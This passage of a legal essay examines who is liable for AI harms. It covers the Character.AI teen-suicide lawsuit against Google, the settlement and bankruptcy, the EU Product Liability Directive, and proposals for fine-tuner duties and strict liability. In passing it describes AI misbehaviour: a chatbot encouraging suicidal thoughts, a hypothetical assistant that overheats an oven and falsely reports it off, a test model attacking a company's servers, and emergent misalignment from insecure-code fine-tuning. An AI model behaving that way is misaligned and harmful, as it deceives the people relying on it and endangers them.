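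If the complaint is accurate, people at Google had anticipated this kind of harm, and the company kept LaMDA private in response. That decision did not bind the start-up that Google engineers later founded.

### When a supplier is liable for the finished product

Garcia's main theory was that Google had made a component of Character.AI. In US law, a company that sells a sound component is normally not liable when another company builds it into a defective product. It also has no duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product, as The Florida Bar explains. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* has two exceptions. The supplier can be liable if:

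- the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm; or
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Courts in several states use this test. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted Section 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). The California Supreme Court has used almost the same wording, as quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

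The rule exists because a supplier would otherwise have to check the work of a company that is already responsible for the product and usually understands it better. A supplier does not necessarily lose this protection by working closely with a customer. In a 2006 case about Saturn cars, a federal court in Florida held that designing the seats with Saturn did not by itself amount to substantial participation by the seat maker.

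### A component with no single intended product

The Restatement's commentary applies the rule to machines with many functions as well as to simple parts such as valves and switches. A general-purpose model resembles a machine with many functions, since it works by itself but customers can also build it into a tax adviser, a game or a companion for lonely teenagers.

It is difficult to say when a general-purpose model is itself defective. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. A model that talks like a person with feelings may be excellent for a novelist writing dialogue but dangerous for a 14-year-old who believes it. Removing this ability would make the model worse for the novelist, so the defect seems to lie in the combination of the model and the app.

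Other faults are bad in nearly every product, as when the hypothetical model alters unusual invoices. Encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts is another such fault, at least in a model sold for conversation, and a supplier could hardly call conversations about suicide unusual. OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). At the same rate, an app with 20 million weekly users would have 30,000 such users. If a supplier could have trained its model to respond safely without making it much less useful, a claimant would have a good argument that the model itself was defective.

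The second exception depends on what the supplier did for the particular customer. The table applies it to four common arrangements, though courts could rule differently on some of them.

| What the model supplier does | Substantial participation in the product's design? |
| --- | --- |
| Publishes a model that the customer downloads | Probably not |
| Sells ordinary API access, with general safety advice | Probably not |
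| Fine-tunes the model to the customer's specification | Unclear |
| Helps to design the chatbot's personality, filters and age limits | Probably |

This could discourage a supplier from helping. A company that sells to anyone and asks no questions is in the second row, while one that sends engineers to make a children's chatbot safer may end up in the fourth. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation, which reduces the problem. So a supplier could probably ask a toymaker for test results, as OpenAI might have done with the Kumma teddy bear, without becoming liable for the toy. It would run a greater risk of liability if it redesigned the toy's safeguards.

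### What the court decided in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway allowed every claim to proceed except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She decided only that those facts, if proved, could make the defendants liable.

Her ruling that the app could count as a product was important for all of them, because strict liability for defects applies only to products. She allowed Garcia to sue over the app's design, such as the missing age checks or the humanlike mannerisms, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Conway was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

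The District Court held that Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not be enough to make Google liable. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. Google supplied computing power too, and according to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without its chips. The court held that these contributions together could amount to substantial participation.

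The part of this reasoning about chips is weaker. A product may need rented computers just as it needs electricity, but the second exception requires the supplier to participate in the product's design, and chips do not determine whether a chatbot claims to be human. If Google supplied the underlying model, it acted much more like a component maker. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Matt Bergman, a lawyer for Garcia, nevertheless called the decision historic because Google could be liable for supplying the "digital infrastructure" behind the app.

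The aiding-and-abetting claim required Garcia to show that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing and gave it substantial help. Conway held that Google's internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google had this knowledge. She also noted that Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to this customer, unlike a social network that offers everyone the same service.

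A jury might not have made that inference, because a company can know about a flaw in its own unreleased model without knowing that another company is selling a product with the same flaw. This use of the reports also illustrates Ramakrishnan's concern that developers who study risks create evidence against themselves.

Few model suppliers are as close to a customer as Google was to Character.AI. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes a "complex history" in which the technology began inside Google, left with the founders and partly returned. A provider that sells API access to a customer it has no other ties to could reasonably argue that the decision to let the lawsuit proceed has little bearing on its own liability.

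### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google before the case reached a jury, a court filing showed on 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen it.

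The settlement did not resolve whether Google had supplied any component, whether the model was defective or whether the app had caused Sewell's death. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from Google. Similar lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT do not raise the question of a component supplier's liability, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product.

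In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age verification. It could have taken both steps earlier without Google's help, which is a strong reason to regard it as the main owner of the risk to children.

### The bankruptcy and sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

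Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8–9 million a month in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so the lawsuits were probably not its main problem.

On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer worth over $32 million. Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The bankruptcy court still had to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for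 $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer generally gets the app without the old debts, and people with claims from before the sale must seek payment from whatever money is left in the bankrupt company. The buyer would still be responsible for what it does with the app after the sale.

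### When the company closest to the harm cannot pay

When a company goes bankrupt in the US, its assets usually go first to secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy and certain other debts. Injured people normally share what is left with other ordinary creditors, although liability insurance may separately pay some of the injured people's claims. Bankruptcy also halts lawsuits against the company, but usually not those against other defendants, so a wealthy technology supplier may become the only practical target.

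Even a successful claim against the supplier may not make up the loss. In most negligence and product liability cases in Florida, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a family wins $10 million, and the bankrupt company's ordinary creditors get 20 cents for each dollar they are owed. If the supplier is liable at all, its share of the fault is 20%. (The figures are invented.)

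| Rule | Supplier pays | Bankrupt company pays | Family receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier is not liable | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Each pays its own share | $2 million | $1.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Supplier must cover the whole award | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

The third rule compensates the family best. It may also prevent harm, because a company with little money has too little reason to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an app has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm, and a $100,000 safeguard would prevent it. The expected harm is $500,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the app company has only $2 million to lose, its expected loss is $20,000, and it saves money by not buying the safeguard. A supplier facing the full $50 million would insist on the safeguard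 before selling the model.

This works only if the supplier knows what the customer is building. A model provider with thousands of API customers cannot inspect every product, and customers can change a product the day after it is inspected. The provider may find it cheaper to turn away whole categories of customer. If a small charity's crisis chatbot brings in $5,000 a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $10 million judgment, the expected cost is $10,000. The provider would refuse the charity even if the chatbot helped far more people than it harmed. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, similarly argues against strict liability for AI because he thinks it would discourage systems that are beneficial overall.

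Suppliers have reacted this way before. In 1990 Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. The component rule largely favored suppliers, and DuPont generally won, but the cases were expensive. The threat of litigation led DuPont and other suppliers to limit what they sold to makers of permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

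DuPont's experience is a good argument against making suppliers liable simply because they have money. The argument is weaker when a supplier knows about a specific danger in a customer's product and keeps supplying that customer, or when it helped design the dangerous feature, because it does not have to inspect thousands of products to prevent the harm. A customer's bankruptcy makes it more urgent to decide whether the supplier was at fault, but it is not evidence of fault.

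Supplier liability would also do little about open models, since their developers cannot withdraw downloaded copies. Before its bankruptcy, Character Technologies had begun to cut costs by training open models further instead of developing its own.

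## The EU Product Liability Directive: defects nobody could have discovered

In the EU, the maker of a defective product has to compensate the people it injures even if the maker was careful. The main exception is for defects that nobody could have discovered with the science of the time, so courts have to decide whether a risk was undiscoverable or the company missed it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first put on the EU market, or into service there, from 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A chatbot launched in 2025 could come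 under the new rules when its maker replaces the model behind it.

### Who can claim, and for what

Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, it is, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not mention general-purpose models separately, but a model is probably software. It can also be a component, which means any item, tangible or not, that a company builds into a product or connects to it.

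The directive does not treat information as a product, so there is some doubt about whether it covers bad advice from a chatbot. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. No court has decided whether a chatbot that gave the same advice would be supplying information or malfunctioning.

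Only people, not companies, can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. It excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless they come with one of these kinds of damage.

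Most of the losses in the earlier cases would fall outside these limits, even if they had occurred in the EU after 9 December:

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| The tenant's home, after the assistant named her | Probably not, unless the episode made her ill |
| Overpayments caused by the bookkeeping assistant | No, the losses are financial |
| PocketOS's database | No, the data belonged to a business |
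| Hugging Face's repairs | No, the victim is a company |
| A child's burns after following the Kumma bear's advice | Possibly, if the advice counts as a defect in the bear |
| The death of a Character.AI user | Possibly, if the family proves that a defect caused it |

The directive is generous to victims whose losses it covers. It removes a €500 deduction for property damage, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and neither a contract nor national law can cap what the victim recovers. Victims normally have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right expires ten years after the product went on the market (25 for injuries that are slow to appear).

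The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The victim does not have to explain how an AI system works internally.

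### How far the member states have got

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament later that month, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

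If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a person injured there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994). National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

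### What counts as knowledge, and whose

The exception for undiscoverable defects is called the development-risk defence. The maker must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The leading ruling on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. The UK's version of the 1985 rules allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that a company might escape liability just by taking its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability into negligence. The UK replied that its wording meant the same as the directive's.

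The UK won because its law put the burden of proof on the producer and did not limit which knowledge counted, and because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the directive. But the Court interpreted the defence strictly. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research in any field, regardless of what is usual in the producer's industry. Courts presume that the producer knew about this research, even if nobody on its staff had read it. The new directive keeps this approach.

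The Court added that the knowledge must have been accessible, and left national courts to decide what that means. Its advocate general, Giuseppe Tesauro, had thought it unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about a study that a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. That example is less convincing now that a company can use a model to search and translate almost anything online. A rival's unpublished test results would probably still be inaccessible.

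A maker must also show that nobody *could* have discovered the defect, which is much harder than showing that nobody had. For example, researchers discovered the broad effects of fine-tuning a model on insecure code only in 2025, but they used ordinary methods. A company that had sold an affected model in 2024 could truthfully have said the problem was unknown, but its defence would probably still have failed.

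Courts have disagreed about known risks that nobody can detect in a particular item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge refused the defence to suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C because they knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which bags did. Two years earlier, a Dutch court had allowed the defence for blood infected with HIV because no test could have found the virus in that donation.

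On the English view, a model developer could hardly use the defence for false statements, since it is well known that models make them. For a less familiar fault, the result would depend on how broadly the judge described it, as with foreseeability in negligence. If the judge described it only as a model behaving unexpectedly, the defence would be almost useless for AI, because people have known for years that models sometimes do this.

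Recital 32 of the directive, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, provides that a manufacturer who designs a product able "to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Victims will quote this, but a recital cannot override an article, and the defence in Article 11 has no exception for AI. The two are easier to reconcile if the recital only means that unexpected behaviour can count as a defect. The manufacturer may then still try to prove that nobody could have discovered it. No court has ruled on this.

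### Why continuing control matters

Under the 1985 rules, only knowledge available when the maker put the product into circulation could defeat the defence. Research published after a car left the factory did not deprive the carmaker of it.

The new defence also refers to "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another company. A provider that runs a model on its own computers keeps control until it retires the model, so it has to keep up with research until then.

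The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so a maker might argue that it can choose the earlier date, when less was known. That reading would make the new reference to the period of control pointless, and the recital on the defence mentions only that period. Courts will probably require the maker to show that the defect stayed undiscoverable until the harm occurred.

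The directive gives makers no grace period for repairs. If researchers publish a way to detect a fault and somebody is hurt four days later, the maker may already have lost the defence, even if a repair would take months. The maker would then need to withdraw the product or restrict what it does.

Makers have a separate defence for defects that arose after they put a product on the market. They cannot use it if the cause was software or a substantial modification within their control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a maker that could have issued a necessary one and didn't may have to pay for the resulting damage.

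### Components, modifications and shared liability

When a product company builds a defective model into its product, the victim can claim from the product company, the model's maker or both. As under the US rules on components, the model's maker is liable only if the model itself was defective. It also has a defence if the problem came from the product's design or the product company's instructions. If the letting agency's assistant had caused a kind of harm the directive covers, the model's maker could have argued that the problem came from the link to the old letters.

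If both companies are liable, each owes the victim the full amount, so the model's maker pays all of it if the product company is bankrupt. If both are solvent, whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

A liability cap in the companies' contract might reduce that contribution. The directive expressly lets a product company waive, by contract, its right of recourse against a small software firm. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that Germany considered its existing contract law sufficient. National law determines whether a large model provider can get the same protection from its standard terms, and the answer is not yet clear.

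A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. The AI Act has its own test for substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the directive only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. The original maker can still be held liable for defects that existed before the modification.

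### One fault in three supply chains

Suppose a company in Germany starts selling a home assistant in January 2027 that runs on a general-purpose model and controls the heating and the oven. After a certain sequence of ordinary requests, the model turns the oven to full heat at night and reports that the oven is off. No known test can reveal this fault until researchers publish one on 1 June. The fault causes a fire that injures a resident and destroys her belongings, at a total cost of €300,000.

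Suppose the model runs behind an API and the provider updates it every month, but none of the updates fixes the fault. If the fire happens in April, both companies have a good argument that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the resident or her insurer bears the loss. If it happens in September, both companies have probably lost that defence and are liable for the full €300,000.

It doesn't matter that the product company couldn't see inside the model or run the new test, because courts presume that it knew about the research, and it could have disconnected the oven. The provider might argue that the real defect was a product design that let a model heat an oven unsupervised. If a court agreed, the product company alone would be liable.

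The product company downloads the weights and runs its own copy of the model, which the developer cannot change. The product company can still update the assistant and replace the model, so it is probably liable for the September fire.

The developer's position is much less certain. It can argue that its control ended when it released the weights, so only knowledge from January counts. But control depends on being able to supply updates, not install them, and a developer that regularly publishes corrected versions seems able to do so. Publishing a fix in July might even help prove that it was still in control, whereas if it had stopped supporting the model altogether, it would probably escape liability. A court could avoid this odd result by holding that control over a copy ends once the developer can no longer change it.

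The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its product remains liable for it. Software does not qualify for the exemption just because it is free. Januschewsky, who writes software for his own business, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. Model weights that a developer gives away to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify either, but no court has decided this.

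**The product company fine-tunes the downloaded model on household commands.** As the maker of the assistant, the company is probably liable for the September fire whether or not the fine-tuning was a substantial modification. If the fault was already in the original model, the developer is in the same uncertain position as before. If the fine-tuning created the fault, the developer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist in the version it released. The two companies could check this by running the new test on the original weights.

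Substantial modification would matter more if a specialist firm had fine-tuned the model and sold it to the product company. That firm might then count as the manufacturer of the modified model. To avoid liability, it would have to prove that the defect lay in a part its training had not affected. Such proof is easy to imagine for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder for a model, because training on insecure code can change its answers on unrelated subjects such as marriage.

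When a product company fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the provider carries out the training, so the modification is probably within its control and it stays liable alongside the product company. A developer that publishes weights under a licence allowing anyone to fine-tune them has also, in a sense, authorised modifications. Courts will have to decide whether this general permission counts as control.

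| How the product company uses the model | Fire in April | Fire in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through an API | Probably nobody is liable | Probably both companies |
| Downloaded weights | Probably nobody | Probably the product company; the developer's liability is unsettled |
| Downloaded and fine-tuned, fault in the original | Probably nobody | The same |
| Downloaded and fine-tuned, fault caused by fine-tuning | Probably nobody | Probably the product company alone |

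All the April results assume that the defence is available for unexpected AI behaviour, which recital 32 puts in some doubt.

### Countries without the defence

The resident's chances after an April fire would be much better in Finland, which has long excluded the defence and, according to Reed Smith, will continue to do so. She would only have to show that the assistant was defective and caused the fire. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany does not allow it for genetically engineered products.

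A country that already excludes the defence may keep doing so if it notifies the Commission. New exclusions must be limited to specific categories of product, serve a public interest such as health or security, and be proportionate. A country proposing one must also wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. For example, a government could try to exclude the defence for home assistants that control appliances, but it could no longer exclude it for all products.

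An early draft of the European rules, from the 1970s, did not allow the defence. The reasoning was that somebody has to bear the cost of an undiscoverable defect, and the maker can spread it across all its customers. If 100,000 households buy the assistant and there is one fire, spreading the cost adds €3 to the price of each assistant.

One fault in a shared model might cause 1,000 fires instead of one, as insurers fear, and the cost would then be €3,000 per household. A company cannot take precautions against a defect it cannot discover, but it can limit the damage by not letting a model control an oven without an independent cut-off. Finland's experience suggests that companies can operate without the defence for undiscoverable defects, but Finland is a small market, and its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if Germany and France excluded the defence too.

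### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

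The break-in at Hugging Face revived the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament had argued that the public and European businesses were not fully protected when AI companies' experiments went wrong. In a debate in October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.

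Her example is weaker than her proposal, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software much like the charger. The directive has gaps for losses to businesses, financial and privacy losses, and harm from models that a company has neither put on the market nor put into service. If a model in testing attacks a company's servers, that company cannot claim under the directive.

Reviving the 2022 proposal would only partly fill these gaps. It would make fault easier to prove, perhaps for some business victims too, but would leave the question of which losses can be compensated largely to national law. It would also do little for the resident after the April fire, because a company is seldom at fault for missing a defect that nobody could have discovered.

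Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, opposed new rules in the debate. She argued that Europe already has a full rulebook in the Act, parts of which are not yet in force. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. That is a reasonable argument against more safety duties, but the Act's fines do not compensate anyone.

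A better argument for waiting is that nobody knows how well the new product liability rules will work. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects their practical effect on software faults to become clear only with the first judgments. Those judgments will take some time, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), because the rules cover only new products. Meanwhile, victims can sue under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. Waiting is harder to defend when somebody else's test harms a business, because no judgment under the directive will extend its protection to companies.

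## Proposals for naming an owner in advance

In most of the cases so far, the argument over who should have dealt with a risk began only after it had caused harm. Lawyers, economists and risk managers have proposed ways to settle this earlier. Some would make a company responsible for managing unexpected risks, while others decide only who pays for them.

### Dividing duties by control and knowledge

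One approach gives each duty to the company best able to carry it out. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases the division on four principles:

- **Control:** the more a company controls the design or operation of an AI system, the more responsible it is for preventing harm.
- **Foreseeability:** a duty belongs to whoever can reasonably foresee the harm and prevent it.
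- **Benefit:** a company that profits from AI should bear a matching share of the burden.
- **Capability:** a duty belongs to whoever has the expertise, money and access to fulfil it.

A model provider would therefore test for general faults, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, and a hospital would check a diagnostic system on its own patients. If a fine-tuner and a provider disagreed about who should fix a fault, Teichmann would ask which of them controls that aspect of the model and can deal with it.

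*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a similar voluntary rule. Under this rule, a company should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful, or substantially more of either than others in the chain. It should also do so if it could develop that capability.

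These proposals are hard to apply to a risk that no party knew about. In the previous section's oven fire, neither the model provider nor the product company could have discovered the fault before June. The provider controlled the model, the product company controlled the link to the oven, and both made money from the product. Each company could accurately point to the other's role, although Teichmann writes that under his principles "none can evade responsibility by pointing fingers".

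Barrett and colleagues' phrase about the opportunity to develop a capability partly answers the question. The provider could have searched for unknown faults in its model, and the product company could have assumed that the model would sometimes fail and fitted an independent cut-off to the oven. Neither job requires knowing what the fault is. This seems a good way to decide who manages an unforeseen risk, but it leaves open who pays if both companies do their jobs and the house still burns down. Teichmann expects liability law to help the victim, partly through the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn.

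A company also can't tell whether it knows more than the others unless it knows what they know. That is hard to find out when the supply chain keeps changing, and *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes AI supply chains as already more complex than the Act anticipated. It would help if the product company owned every risk in its product by default until another company accepted that risk in writing, although the product company would need a right to the information and help required to manage those risks.

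### Duties for fine-tuners

Fine-tuners are a natural target for regulation because they can undo a provider's safety work, and there are a great many of them. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) cite a count of over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They warn that the cost of complying could drive start-ups out of the market and that some firms would ignore the rules.

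They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance, and with a duty on the original developers to consider how others might modify their models. If modified models still cause enough harm, regulators could apply a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the fine-tuner has no new duties.
2. Has the fine-tuner knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to the model's safeguards? If so, it has duties.
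3. If not, does it have another reason to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk? A warning from the provider would be one such reason, and a large amount of computation might be another.

A fine-tuner that meets the test would have to register with the authorities, describe what it changed, and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has put adequate protections in place. It could do the last of these by showing that the provider's safety case, the documented argument that the model is safe enough, still holds.

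The test is sensible for a firm that removes safeguards on purpose, but it depends on what the fine-tuner knew or had reason to believe. A firm that trained a model on faulty code in 2024, before anyone had described emergent misalignment, would not have met the second or third condition.

Hacker and Holweg's proposal in *The regulation of fine-tuning* depends less on what the firm already knows. It combines a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification might create or increase. A firm that makes a substantial modification would become a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive at the same time. Small firms could follow simpler procedures but would still be fully liable.

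Hacker and Holweg also want the provider to test the original model under standard conditions and the fine-tuner to test its version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the original would let the companies check where a fault came from. If the original behaves well in the tests, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the fine-tuner's changes or use.

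I think that conclusion is premature. In the insecure-code experiment, the fine-tuner would have taken all the blame, although the malicious character may have come from the model's original training. Comparing the two versions shows what triggered a fault, but not which company could have prevented it more easily.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning reconfigures a model's capabilities, so the law should not treat it as ordinary use. The proposed liability regime has five elements:

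- control over the model's capabilities as the basis for assigning responsibility
- a duty of care that lasts throughout the fine-tuning process and changes with it
- separate liability for the training data
- an objective standard for whether an expansion of capabilities was foreseeable
- duties to disclose risks and keep records

The objective standard matters most when a firm did not anticipate a risk. Such a standard normally holds a firm to what a competent firm should have anticipated, so it cannot excuse itself by saying it had never read the research. The small firm that trained a model on landlords' letters would now be expected to know that the training might affect the model's answers on other subjects. Zhang calls a related danger "capability spillover".

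The best objection is that a small firm may be unable to find or repair a fault in a model it did not build. The firm could still run a standard set of tests supplied by the provider, keep its training data and report strange results. This would be much less work than a full risk assessment and would catch faults like the one in the insecure-code experiment, but it would not catch a fault for which nobody has written a test.

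### Strict liability for what remains

Strict liability, which applies even to a careful company, could work as a backstop for AI. A careless company would pay for its share of the harm, and the model provider would pay for any loss that was nobody's fault.

The usual economic argument comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" (whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost) pay for it.

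Suppose a fault in a model would cause $1 million in harm a year. The provider could remove it for $200,000 a year, or each of 400 product companies could guard against it for $2,000, which comes to $800,000. The provider is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the fault is dangerous only in the 20 products that control household appliances, guarding those products costs just $40,000, and the product companies should pay. (These figures are invented.)

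Nobody can do this calculation for a fault nobody has imagined. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more useful test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They asked which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A court then does not have to identify the precaution someone should have taken.

The provider is usually best placed to fix a fault inside a model, because it can study the model and repair it for every customer at once. The product company is better placed to fix a fault in what the model is connected to. Calabresi's reasoning therefore supports making the provider pay for unexplained faults in the model, but not for every loss in every product built on it.

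Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues more broadly in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and releasing models with unpredictable capabilities should be treated as an abnormally dangerous activity. US courts already apply strict liability to such activities, including blasting with explosives. In a negligence case, by contrast, the victim generally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this is a poor test when nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, because a developer can take every established precaution and still expose the public to a large risk.

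He also proposes punitive damages for accidents that come close to a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected cost of $100 million, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a small, related accident. If the developer had to pay an extra $1 billion after the small accident, its expected bill would rise by the same $100 million, giving it a financial reason to take the larger danger seriously.

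Strict liability also encourages developers to look for unforeseen risks. A strictly liable developer pays whether or not it knew of a danger, so it gains by finding the fault before it causes harm. Under negligence, a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence against itself, as Ramakrishnan warned. Foreseeability still matters under strict liability, because the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* counts an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk despite reasonable care. A court might find that a model that can run cyberattacks meets this test, but is unlikely to find the same of one that writes birthday messages.

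Providers can object that they make a general-purpose technology and cannot control what customers do with it. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why a technology's other uses should excuse its harmful ones, and they identify six factors that determine when this excuse is persuasive.

A more serious worry is that providers would refuse useful but risky customers, as DuPont did with makers of implants. Making careless companies pay first reduces this problem, and a provider could charge more for dangerous uses. Neither measure helps a developer that gives its model away, since it has no revenue to pay for accidents and cannot repair the copies. Strict liability is easiest to defend for a provider that sells access to a model on its own computers, and for physical harm that a fault in the model caused.

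### Compulsory insurance and a shared fund

Some proposals would require AI companies to carry insurance or contribute to a common fund, so that somebody can pay. Nuclear power is the usual comparison, because governments had to decide who would pay for a disaster before one happened.

The main international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable and generally protect its suppliers from lawsuits. Lawyers call this "channelling". A victim does not have to find out whether the operator, the builder or the maker of a valve was at fault.

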